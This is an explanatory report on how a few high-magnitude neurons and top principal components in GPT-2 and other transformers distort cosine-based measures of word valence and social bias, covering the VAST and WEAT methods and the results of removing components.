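# Do high-magnitude neurons and outlier principal components in language models carry word meaning and social bias?

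## What are high-magnitude neurons, and how are word meaning and bias measured?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and rework that list in stages to predict what comes next. In many transformers, a handful of these numbers are far larger than the rest. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) examined GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and found that 8 of the 768 numbers in its final list make up more than 80% of the list's length as a vector. They called these eight positions high-magnitude neurons.

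Researchers also use the same lists to study what a model has learned about words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar lists, so researchers can check whether *kindness* is closer to pleasant words than *torture* is, or whether European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are. The oversized numbers may encode pleasantness and stereotypes, or they may encode something else and be so large that they obscure the information in the other 760 positions. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded the latter.

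### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A transformer works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. GPT-2's designers built its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single symbols and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Of the 13,915 English words in one list that Wolfe and Caliskan used, GPT-2 has a single token for 8,421 and splits the other 5,494 into pieces.

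The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens (only earlier ones in GPT-2), and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is its **hidden state**. Layer 0 is the lookup table's output, and layer 12 is the top layer. The model multiplies the top layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token.

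Because attention brings in context, *bank* has one hidden state after "river" and another after "savings". A contextualized word embedding is a hidden state used to represent a word. Older systems such as GloVe give each word a single fixed vector, computed from counts of the words that occur near it. Researchers first used most of the measuring tools described below on GloVe and later applied them to transformers, where the problem with large coordinates became severe.

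### What counts as a neuron, and as a large one

Researchers use "neuron" loosely. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of any component's output, so a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64. Here, as in the VAST paper, a **neuron** is one coordinate of the hidden state, which has 768 coordinates in GPT-2. The units inside the feed-forward networks are different, and this report calls them feed-forward neurons. A high-magnitude neuron is a coordinate whose absolute value is much larger than that of most others.

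Some coordinates are large nearly all the time. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, call these **outlier dimensions**, and others call them rogue dimensions. They ran 50,000 text fragments through a model, ranked the absolute values of all coordinates in a layer across all the fragments, and counted the top 1% as extreme. They defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate that is extreme for at least half of the fragments. In the last layers of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

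A **massive activation**, by contrast, appears only at particular tokens or positions, often the first token or a punctuation mark. According to Macocco and colleagues, a model typically has four or fewer massive activations, which reach about a thousand times the mean and are most prominent in the middle layers. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) requires an absolute value above 100, but lowers this threshold for small models, where the same pattern appears at lower values. Massive activations still occur in newer designs. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive and traces their onset to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network.

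The top-layer hidden state of a word at the end of a short sentence will almost always contain outlier dimensions but seldom, if ever, massive activations. Macocco and colleagues looked for massive activations in the last layers of the eight models they studied and found none.

### Coordinates, directions and principal components

If each word were a point on a map, its two coordinates would be how far east and how far north it lies. East and north are directions, and so is north-east, which mixes the two equally. Neurons in a language model are like these coordinates. Each one corresponds to a direction, but most directions combine many neurons. A property such as pleasantness could therefore vary along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron, and deleting a neuron is not generally the same as deleting a direction.

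A coordinate can be large without being informative. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, distinguish coordinates with a large average value from those that vary widely between words. In the last layer of XLNet, another transformer, they found a coordinate with an average value of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were 180 for every word, it would be useless for telling *tulip* from *wasp*. If it instead ranged from 100 to 260 depending on the word, it would separate words more strongly than all the other coordinates combined, though the separation might have nothing to do with meaning. A coordinate can also vary widely while averaging zero, in which case a chart of averages would not reveal it.

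Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It first subtracts the mean, so that the points are centred at zero. The first **principal component** is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction in which they vary most at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the points on the map form a narrow band running north-east, the first component runs along the band and combines both coordinates.

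If the map is stretched so that the variance is 100 from east to west and still 1 from north to south, the cigar becomes a thin streak and the first component points almost due east. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two coordinates, the component tilts less than three degrees from the east-west axis. When one coordinate's variance is much larger than the others', the first component is nearly the same as that coordinate. Wolfe and Caliskan rely on this when they use principal components to extract GPT-2's high-magnitude neurons.

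High-magnitude neurons and top principal components overlap heavily in GPT-2's top layer, but they are not the same. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes any coordinate that is large but constant, so it picks up only large coordinates that also vary. When several large coordinates rise and fall together, a top component can be a mixture of them.

### Similarity between words

The usual measure of how alike two word vectors *u* and *v* are is **cosine similarity**, the cosine of the angle between them:

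$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i} u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the two lengths, so only direction counts. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A single coordinate's product can outweigh the other 767. When that happens, even unrelated words come out as highly similar, which is called anisotropy.

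### Valence and the people who rated it

Testing whether a model's vectors capture meaning requires an aspect of meaning that people have already measured. Wolfe and Caliskan chose **valence**, how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the emotional meaning of words varies along three main dimensions: evaluation, potency and activity. Researchers now usually call these valence, dominance and arousal, and valence is the strongest of the three. Valence also suits tests on single words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) notes that arousal depends on the situation, which is missing when a word appears alone, whereas valence is a more stable property of the word itself.

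The human ratings come from three English lexica. Bellezza's lexicon, from 1986, has 399 words that college students rated for pleasantness on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of its words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, which makes it the easiest of the three for a model to match. Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), from 1999, has 1,034 words that psychology students rated from 1 to 9. Warriner's lexicon, from 2013, extends ANEW to 13,915 words, with ratings from 1,827 online workers.

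People agree closely when they rate the valence of words. *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) compared ratings for the 381 words that all three lexica share and found correlations of at least .97 between every pair of lexica, although different people had rated the words in different decades. Disagreement among raters is therefore a poor explanation for a mismatch between a model's valence scores and the ratings. Researchers now also have the much larger NRC-VAD lexicon, which covers 44,728 words.

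### From reaction times to vectors

The tool for getting a valence score out of a model descends from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words into paired categories as fast as possible. Most people are quicker when flowers share a response with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their building block is the association of one word *w* with two opposed sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*:

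$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If *A* holds pleasant words and *B* unpleasant ones, a positive result means that *w* lies closer to the pleasant set. The **single-category Word Embedding Association Test (SC-WEAT)** divides this difference by the spread of all the cosines involved:

$$d(w)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

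The result is an effect size, *d*, measured in standard deviations. Caliskan and colleagues first used the formula with male and female attribute words, and found that the scores of 50 occupation words correlated at .90 with the share of women in those jobs. Toney-Wails and Caliskan replaced these attribute words with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to measure valence.

A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Let the word be *tulip*, with three attribute words on each side.

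| Attribute word | Set | Cosine with *tulip* |
|---|---|---|
| love | pleasant | 0.60 |
| peace | pleasant | 0.50 |
| gift | pleasant | 0.34 |
| grief | unpleasant | 0.40 |
| poison | unpleasant | 0.26 |
| filth | unpleasant | 0.18 |

The cosines average 0.48 for the pleasant words and 0.28 for the unpleasant words, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of all six cosines is about 0.141. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives *d* ≈ 1.42, a strong association with the pleasant words. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the two sets are the same size, *d* must lie between −2 and 2.

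To check whether a lean like that could arise by chance, the permutation test reshuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to divide six words into two groups of three. Only one of them, which swaps *gift* for *grief*, gives a larger difference than the real grouping, so the *p*-value is 1/20, or .05. With 25 words on each side, there are about 126 trillion ways to divide them, so a program draws a random sample instead.

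The example also shows why the distinction between constant and varying coordinates matters. Adding 0.3 to all six cosines, or halving them all, leaves *d* at 1.42, so a large coordinate that shifts or scales every cosine equally does not affect this measure. A large coordinate that varies from word to word distorts it, because it raises some cosines and lowers others for reasons that may be unrelated to tulips.

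To measure how well a model's vectors reflect valence, researchers score every word in a lexicon this way and compute the Pearson correlation between the scores and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. For hidden states, this correlation is called the **VAST score**. Toney-Wails and Caliskan had reached .88 with static word vectors, which sets a rough standard for good vectors.

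### The ten bias tests

The full **Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)** compares two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as two groups of names:

$$d=\frac{M_X-M_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here *M* is the average of the association *s* over the words of one target set, and σ is the standard deviation of *s* over both target sets. The permutation test for WEAT reshuffles the target words between *X* and *Y* and keeps the attribute words fixed. Caliskan and colleagues ran ten WEAT tests on GloVe, and these have since become the standard set. In the table, the first target goes with the first attribute in the human studies, so a positive *d* matches the stereotype and a negative *d* runs against it.

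| Test | Targets (*X* / *Y*) | Attributes (*A* / *B*) | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | *d* in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 |
| Instruments | musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 |
| Race 1 | European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 |
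| Race 2 | the same groups, names from a hiring study | pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 |
| Race 3 | as in Race 2 | a shorter pleasant / unpleasant list | 16 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Gender 1 | male / female names | career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 |
| Gender 2 | mathematics / arts | male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 |
| Gender 3 | science / arts | male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 |
| Disease | mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 |
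| Age | young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 |

The flower and instrument tests involve no social group. They check whether the vectors reproduce associations that nearly everyone shares. If a model fails them, there is little reason to trust its results on race or gender. Judged by size alone, the disease test is the least reliable of the ten, because it has fewer than the eight words per set that later users of the method ask for.

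A test can give a large *d* even when both groups lie closer to the pleasant words. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, looked at the separate cosines behind the GloVe results. Instruments lie closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones. In the age test, both young and old names lie closer to the pleasant words, but the young names more so. Both tests still give a large *d* with the same sign. A small *d* is also hard to interpret, because WEAT can confirm that a stereotype is present in a set of vectors but cannot prove that it is absent, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out. If something in the vectors blocks the measurement, the result looks the same as if there were no bias.

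### Carrying or masking

The dominant directions, meaning the high-magnitude neurons and the top principal components that largely coincide with them, could relate to word meaning and social bias in two ways. They may **carry** both, because a model represents important features, such as pleasantness (valence), with large values. Or they may **mask** both, because valence and stereotypes are encoded in the many small coordinates while the few large ones dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel had already taken a view like the masking one for word similarity in general, and Wolfe and Caliskan extended it to valence and social bias.

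The readings make opposite predictions, so researchers can test them by removing the top few components from the model's hidden states and scoring the states again. If those components carry valence, the VAST score should fall, and the WEAT effect sizes should shrink towards zero because the associations are removed too. The discarded components alone should also predict the human ratings well. If the components instead mask valence, the VAST score should rise, and the effect sizes should grow in the stereotype-congruent direction.

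The results may not fit either prediction neatly. A component might carry some valence while masking much more, in which case the answer would depend on how many components one removes. Removal might also affect valence and bias differently. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) point out in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that high-variance directions can inflate a measured association as well as compress it, depending on where the word lists lie. If scores rise on some tests after the removal and fall on others, "distortion" describes the components' effect better than "masking".

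Masking also depends on the measure used. Cosine similarity gives larger coordinates more weight, but the model need not, because its later weights can shrink a large coordinate to almost nothing or make use of it. Macocco and colleagues describe one possible use. In most of the models they studied, the last-layer outlier dimensions push the prediction towards very frequent words such as *the* and *and*. The model could need such a dimension even if it distorts a researcher's measurement of valence.

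## How can a few large coordinates distort similarity between words?

Two coordinates are enough to show the problem. Suppose each word has a large first coordinate that has nothing to do with its meaning, and a small second coordinate that is positive for pleasant words and negative for unpleasant ones. Word A is (10, 1) and word B is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{10\cdot 10+1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98$$

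The two words are nearly identical by this measure. Without the first coordinate, A is 1 and B is −1, so their cosine is −1, the lowest possible value.

Here the large coordinate is the same for both words, but it distorts similarity more when it varies. If word C is (−10, 1), it matches A exactly on the second coordinate, yet their cosine is −0.98. If we add a word D at (−10, −1) and spread a large vocabulary evenly over the four points, the average cosine between randomly drawn words is zero. That average shows no distortion, but the cosine between any two words still depends almost entirely on whether their first coordinates have the same sign.

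### How much each coordinate contributes

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so researchers can see exactly where it comes from. Timkey and van Schijndel write the contribution of coordinate *i* as

$$CC_i(u,v)=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For A and B, the contributions are 100/101 and −1/101. Averaging a coordinate's contribution over many random pairs of tokens gives the amount it adds to the mean cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel did this with 500,000 pairs from a sample of English Wikipedia. They compared four transformers with 768 coordinates each: GPT-2, XLNet, and two models that learn by filling in masked words, BERT and RoBERTa. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the mean cosine.

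They also tested whether a few coordinates determine which words appear more similar than others. They removed the top contributors, recomputed all the cosines, and checked how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. The table gives both results for the top layer.

| Model | Mean cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from largest three | Variance explained without the largest | Variance explained without the largest three |
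|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 0.370 | 68.6% | 69.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

In XLNet, one coordinate contributes 97% of the average cosine, and without it the cosines bear almost no relation to the original ones. In GPT-2, the largest contributor accounts for three quarters of the average cosine, but removing it still leaves 82% of the variance explained, so it behaves mostly like the constant 10 in words A and B. The variance explained collapses only after removing the next two coordinates as well, although they contribute just 21% of the average. Average contributions alone would therefore misidentify the main source of distortion in GPT-2.

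For every transformer layer, the published figures for variance explained are identical to three decimals whether three or five coordinates are removed. This looks like a copying error, so GPT-2's 23% may be the result of removing either three or five. A few coordinates do not dominate similarity in the static word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. No single coordinate contributes more than about a tenth of their mean cosine, and after five are removed, the rest still explain at least 93% of the variance.

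Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions when they repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, so switching from cosine to that measure does not avoid the distortion.

### Three ways to correct for large coordinates

If the large coordinates hide information about meaning, reducing their influence should bring a model's similarities closer to people's judgments. Timkey and van Schijndel tested three ways to do this.

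- **Standardization** subtracts each coordinate's mean over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate ends up with the same spread.
- **Removing top components**, a method that Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for static vectors, subtracts the mean vector and then deletes the first few principal components. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted seven.
- **Rank correlation** replaces each value in a word's vector with its rank among the 768 and then correlates the ranks of two words. A value of 180 then counts no more than any other value that happened to come first.

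The first two corrections affect the four-word vocabulary differently. Its mean is zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing, and its first principal component is the first coordinate.

| Pair | Original | Mean subtracted | Standardized | First component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (opposite in pleasantness) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −1 |
| A and C (same pleasantness) | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0 | 1 |

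Standardization keeps the first coordinate but gives it the same weight as the second, while removal deletes it. Removal is better if the coordinate is pure noise and worse if it carries relevant information.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarity scores with human ratings of similarity or relatedness for 4,577 word pairs from four collections. They represented each word by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. Standardization improved agreement with the ratings the most, and it helped in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Rank correlation helped in all layers of all four models, though often by less. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates vary too much for a shift to fix.

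Removing top components generally worked, but it failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, deleting only the first component gave a better result than deleting seven. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of deleted components produced a significant improvement. In the VAST experiment, however, Wolfe and Caliskan removed components from the same layer and found much better valence scores. The two studies measured different properties and built their word vectors differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they show that the success of removal depends on such choices.

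After correction, similarity scores from these models' later layers agreed with human judgments about as well as scores from the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had found poor agreement in the last layers, and some concluded that those layers had become too specialised for prediction to represent word meaning well. The information was there, but uncorrected cosine similarity had hidden it. Ono and colleagues later found the same for GPT-2's last layer using whitening, which rescales all directions to equal variance. Whitening raised the correlation with human ratings from .263 to .620 on one set of word pairs and from .097 to .411 on another.

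### Anisotropy in GPT-2

The usual measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine of random word pairs. In a space with no preferred direction, that mean would be zero, and in 768 dimensions 95% of pairs would have a cosine between about −0.07 and 0.07.

Kawin Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in several language models in 2019. It was highest in the top layer of GPT-2, where any two words had a cosine similarity above 0.99, according to Wolfe and Caliskan's summary in the VAST paper. In the later layers, two different words could be almost as similar as two uses of the same word. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated this work, then removed the five coordinates that contributed most to anisotropy in each layer. The mean cosine similarity fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model, and two uses of the same word became clearly more similar than two random words. They concluded that anisotropy comes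 from a few coordinates and is not a property of the space as a whole.

In 2026, Ono and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.997 for GPT-2's top layer, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.821 for BERT, compared with 0.192 for GloVe and 0.059 for word2vec. Timkey and van Schijndel also found an extreme value for GPT-2, but their figures are lower, especially for BERT (0.370). Sampling probably explains part of the gap, because Timkey and van Schijndel compared individual tokens, while Ono and colleagues drew their reference sample from whole sentences.

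The SC-WEAT valence score does not change when all the cosines shift or shrink together, so a mean cosine of 0.997 does not by itself invalidate the test. The score depends entirely on what produces the differences between cosines, which are small in GPT-2 (a standard deviation of 0.003). If two or three large coordinates produce those differences, the score mostly reflects those coordinates.

### GPT-2 and CLIP

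CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with captions, is a natural comparison for GPT-2. Its text encoder is a slightly modified GPT-2, also with 12 layers, but OpenAI used **contrastive** training instead of training it to predict the next token. CLIP turns each caption and each image into a vector, and contrastive training raises the cosine between a caption and its own image while lowering the cosine between that caption and the other images in the batch. If all caption vectors pointed the same way, CLIP could not tell the captions apart, so the training works directly against anisotropy in these vectors.

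Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, compared the two models without correction. They measured the geometry on 10,000 words in sentences but ran the valence and similarity tests on isolated words.

| Measure | GPT-2 | CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the hidden state | 768 | 512 |
| Mean cosine, top layer | .96 | .24 |
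| Share of vector length in the five largest coordinates, top layer | over 97% | 39% |
| Correlation with human valence ratings, top layer | .33 | .72 |
| Correlation with human valence ratings, best layer | .76 (layer 7) | .88 (layer 4) |
| Correlation with SimLex-999 similarity ratings, top layer | .11 | .39 |

The figures for vector length show how little GPT-2's smaller coordinates can affect cosine similarity. Suppose that two words have the same five largest coordinates, and that "share of length" means the length of those five alone divided by the length of the whole vector. The other 763 coordinates in GPT-2 can then together change the cosine by at most about 0.06 in either direction, compared with up to 0.85 for the other 507 in CLIP.

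The contrastive training compares images only with the vector for the whole caption, which CLIP takes from the caption's final token, but the hidden states of individual words changed too.

GPT-2's valence scores also depend on whether a start-of-text marker precedes the word. The score of .33 comes from a run with the marker, and without it the score drops to .25. In layer 7 the difference is larger, .76 with the marker and .59 without. The likely reason is that the word comes first when there is no marker. Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of tokens in first position have a mean cosine above .99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, against .623 for tokens elsewhere.

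The comparison is consistent with the idea that large coordinates mask valence, since valence is easier to read from the model with less concentrated vectors. But it doesn't prove this, because the models also differ in other ways. CLIP was trained on image captions, which may itself have improved how it represents word meaning. Wolfe and Caliskan note that they could not separate the effect of contrastive training from the effect of images.

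Ono and colleagues measured two models from the SimCSE family, which applies contrastive training to BERT and RoBERTa using only text. Their mean cosines were 0.386 and 0.475, about half those of ordinary BERT and RoBERTa, and their uncorrected agreement with human word-similarity ratings was higher. Contrastive training therefore seems to reduce anisotropy even without images, though not as much as in CLIP.

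Concentration is also unlikely to explain the whole gap in quality. Wolfe and Caliskan point out that CLIP's uncorrected vectors still beat GPT-2's corrected vectors on nearly every test. Removing components from GPT-2 is a cleaner test of masking than comparing it with CLIP, because the training data and weights stay the same.

The VAST paper reports that eight neurons account for more than 80% of the vector length in GPT-2's top layer, while the CLIP study reports that five account for more than 97%. Wolfe and Caliskan wrote both papers but don't explain the difference in either. "More than 80%" is strictly compatible with 97%, but it would be a strange way to describe it. They may have used different sentences or defined the share differently. Using squared length in one paper would not be enough to explain the gap, since 97% of the length corresponds to 94% of the squared length. By either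 figure, a tiny fraction of the coordinates accounts for most of the vector's length.

### Do all transformers become anisotropic?

Two papers from 2024 disagree about whether all transformers are anisotropic. If they were, researchers could expect the same measurement problem in every one.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high anisotropy in at least one layer of each of several models that read characters or bytes. Under an older explanation, anisotropy arises because training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in one direction, and the whole set of representations drifts with them. If that were the cause, these models should largely avoid anisotropy, because their input has no rare word pieces. Those that also predicted characters or bytes were often more anisotropic than the others. Language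 is not the cause either, since speech transformers had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for image transformers were mixed, though MiT was close to isotropic and ViT had low values throughout.

Godey and colleagues then looked for a cause in the attention step. A transformer decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and turning the results into weights. They took an untrained transformer layer and added the same vector to all its inputs, which makes the inputs anisotropic. As the added vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning that the weights concentrated on fewer tokens. In saved checkpoints from the training of a BERT model, the average query and the average key gradually came to point in either the same or opposite directions, while attention sharpened. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and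 that anisotropy is a way to get it. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) reported a counterexample in the larger Pythia models, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does and have isotropic embedding spaces. They traced this to the final layer norm, which rescales the coordinates just before the model makes its prediction, and found that training had tuned it towards isotropy. They also found that anisotropy in other models did not develop during training as earlier theories predicted.

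The counterexample disproves the claim that every transformer must end up anisotropic at the output. It is weaker evidence against Godey and colleagues' narrower argument about attention, because a rescaling at the very end could coexist with anisotropy in the layers below. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as highly anisotropic. Wolfe and Caliskan present CLIP, with a top-layer mean of 0.24, as proof that a GPT-2 architecture need not be highly anisotropic, while Godey and colleagues describe speech models as very anisotropic based on values of 0.2 and above.

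Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, followed token vectors through training and found that frequent tokens stay closer to their average position than rare ones do. The correlation between this distance and log frequency was about −0.5 in Pythia and another family of next-token models, and much weaker in EuroBERT, which learns from masked words in several languages. In ten models, they then identified the directions along which, early in training, the hidden states varied most. Those directions received far more of the training updates than comparison directions did, often by a factor of ten or more, and the effect was strongest in the first 30% of training. These results suggest that a few directions become dominant early in training and stay dominant.

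Bernas and colleagues also review evidence that anisotropy is not always harmful, including work in which preserving or increasing it during training improved performance on later tasks. This does not conflict with Timkey and van Schijndel's results, which are about measurement. The Pythia and CLIP results mean that a finding about GPT-2's top layer, one of the most anisotropic measured, may not hold for other transformers and needs to be tested in them.

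## What happens to word valence when the top components are removed?

Deleting the dominant directions should lower a model's valence scores if those directions carry valence, and raise them if they mask it. Wolfe and Caliskan tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, using the deletion method from *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017), a paper on static word vectors.

### How nullification works

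Mu and Viswanath noticed that word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec share a large common part. In GloVe, the mean vector has a length of 3.15, while word vectors have an average length of 8.30. After the mean is subtracted, much of what remains lies along a few directions, perhaps 8 out of 300. Because the mean and these directions influence all words in much the same way, Mu and Viswanath proposed removing both. For a vocabulary *V* in which each word *w* has a vector *v*(*w*), the procedure has three steps.

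1. Compute the mean vector μ and subtract it from every word's vector.
2. Fit PCA to the centred vectors, which gives directions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, each of length 1, in order of decreasing variance.
3. For each of the first *k* directions, measure how far the word lies along it and subtract that part.

$$\mu=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}v(w),\qquad \tilde v(w)=v(w)-\mu$$

$$v'(w)=\tilde v(w)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(u_i^{\top}\tilde v(w)\right)u_i$$

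The term in brackets is a single number, the word's position along direction *i*. After the subtraction, every word's position is zero along each of the *k* directions, so the words no longer differ along them. The new vector has as many coordinates as the old one. The subtraction doesn't change the model, because it is applied to vectors that researchers have already extracted.

Mu and Viswanath's published algorithm has the original vector *v*(*w*) inside the sum, where the formula above has the centred one. Taken literally, their version leaves the same offset in every word's vector, which distorts an SC-WEAT score less than a coordinate that varies from word to word.

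People normally use PCA to keep the strongest directions and discard the weakest. Mu and Viswanath proposed removing the strongest instead, partly on empirical grounds. In static vectors, the top two components track word frequency, which is of little use for judging meaning. They suggested setting *k*, the number of components removed, to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates. That gives 3 for a 300-coordinate vector and 8 (rounded from 7.68) for GPT-2's 768 coordinates. This is a rule of thumb from experiments, and they warned that the best value depends on the vectors and the task. They used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe.

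The benefits for static vectors were modest on word similarity. Across seven collections of word pairs, the agreement of GloVe and word2vec with human ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and on one collection GloVe got worse. Gains were larger on some other tasks, such as a set of sentence-similarity tests from 2013, where GloVe's average score rose from 44.83 to 57.71.

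In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) applied component removal to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, keeping the rule of removing one component per hundred dimensions. They compared it with standardizing each neuron. Both methods generally improved results on word similarity and analogy tasks, and combining them worked best, especially in the higher layers. Component removal alone did little for the top two layers of RoBERTa and XLNet.

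### Removing a component and removing a neuron

The words A (10, 1) and B (10, −1) from the earlier example have a mean of (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The large coordinate is the same for both words, so subtracting the mean sets it to zero before any components are removed.

Deleting a neuron sets one coordinate to zero for every word. This removes the coordinate's constant and varying parts and leaves the other 767 coordinates unchanged. Deleting a principal component removes a weighted mixture of coordinates, so it changes many neurons a little and may leave part of a high-magnitude neuron in place.

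Wolfe and Caliskan found that eight neurons supply more than 80% of the length of a top-layer vector, and they removed eight principal components. However, the rule of thumb for how many components to remove gives eight for any 768-coordinate vector, regardless of how many neurons are large. They link the components to the neurons through PCA's sensitivity to scale, but they don't report how closely the two sets match.

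The top components probably do not match the high-magnitude neurons one to one. Timkey and van Schijndel's results suggest that the largest contributor to cosine similarity in GPT-2's top layer is mostly constant, in which case subtracting the mean would have removed most of it. The VAST result directly concerns a mean vector and eight directions, so extending it to high-magnitude neurons is an inference, though a reasonable one.

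### The design of the VAST experiment

Wolfe and Caliskan put every word of a valence lexicon into a sentence, ran the sentence through GPT-2 and took the word's hidden state at each layer. They did the same with 25 pleasant words, such as *caress*, *freedom* and *sunrise*, and 25 unpleasant ones, such as *filth*, *murder* and *prison*. They then calculated a VAST score for each layer from that layer's hidden states alone.

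A word's hidden state also depends on the sentence around it, so they repeated the procedure in four kinds of context. The examples below assume that people rate *murder* below 2.5 on the nine-point scale. The random sentence is invented.

| Context | Sentence the word receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One drawn at random from a collection of Reddit posts | "My sister is reading a book about a murder" |
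| Bleached | The same nearly empty sentence for every word | "This is murder" |
| Aligned | One that agrees with the word's human rating | "It is very unpleasant to think of murder" |
| Misaligned | One that clashes with the word's human rating | "It is very pleasant to think of murder" |

The aligned context has five versions, from "very unpleasant" through "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" to "very pleasant", and a word's human rating determines which one it gets. In the misaligned context, Wolfe and Caliskan swapped these sentences, so that the most pleasant words received the most unpleasant sentence. Words in the middle of the scale kept the neutral sentence. The 50 attribute words stayed in their aligned sentences, so the misaligned words were compared against a fixed standard.

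The misaligned context is the hardest test of the four. If a hidden state held only the sentence's valence, pleasant words would score as unpleasant and the correlation with human ratings would be negative.

### Scores in the top layer

The table shows the correlations for the 399 words of Bellezza's lexicon in GPT-2's top layer, before and after Wolfe and Caliskan removed the mean and eight components.

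| Context | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .17 | .58 | .41 |
| Bleached | .32 | .76 | .44 |
| Aligned | .42 | .85 | .43 |
| Misaligned | .14 | .54 | .40 |

In the bleached context, the scores explained about 10% of the variance in human ratings before the top components were removed and about 58% afterward. With 399 words, the 95% interval runs from roughly .23 to .41 around the first correlation of .32 and from roughly .72 to .80 around the second of .76, so chance can't account for the change. The gain is also far larger than any Mu and Viswanath had found for word similarity in static vectors, where the largest was less than six points out of 100.

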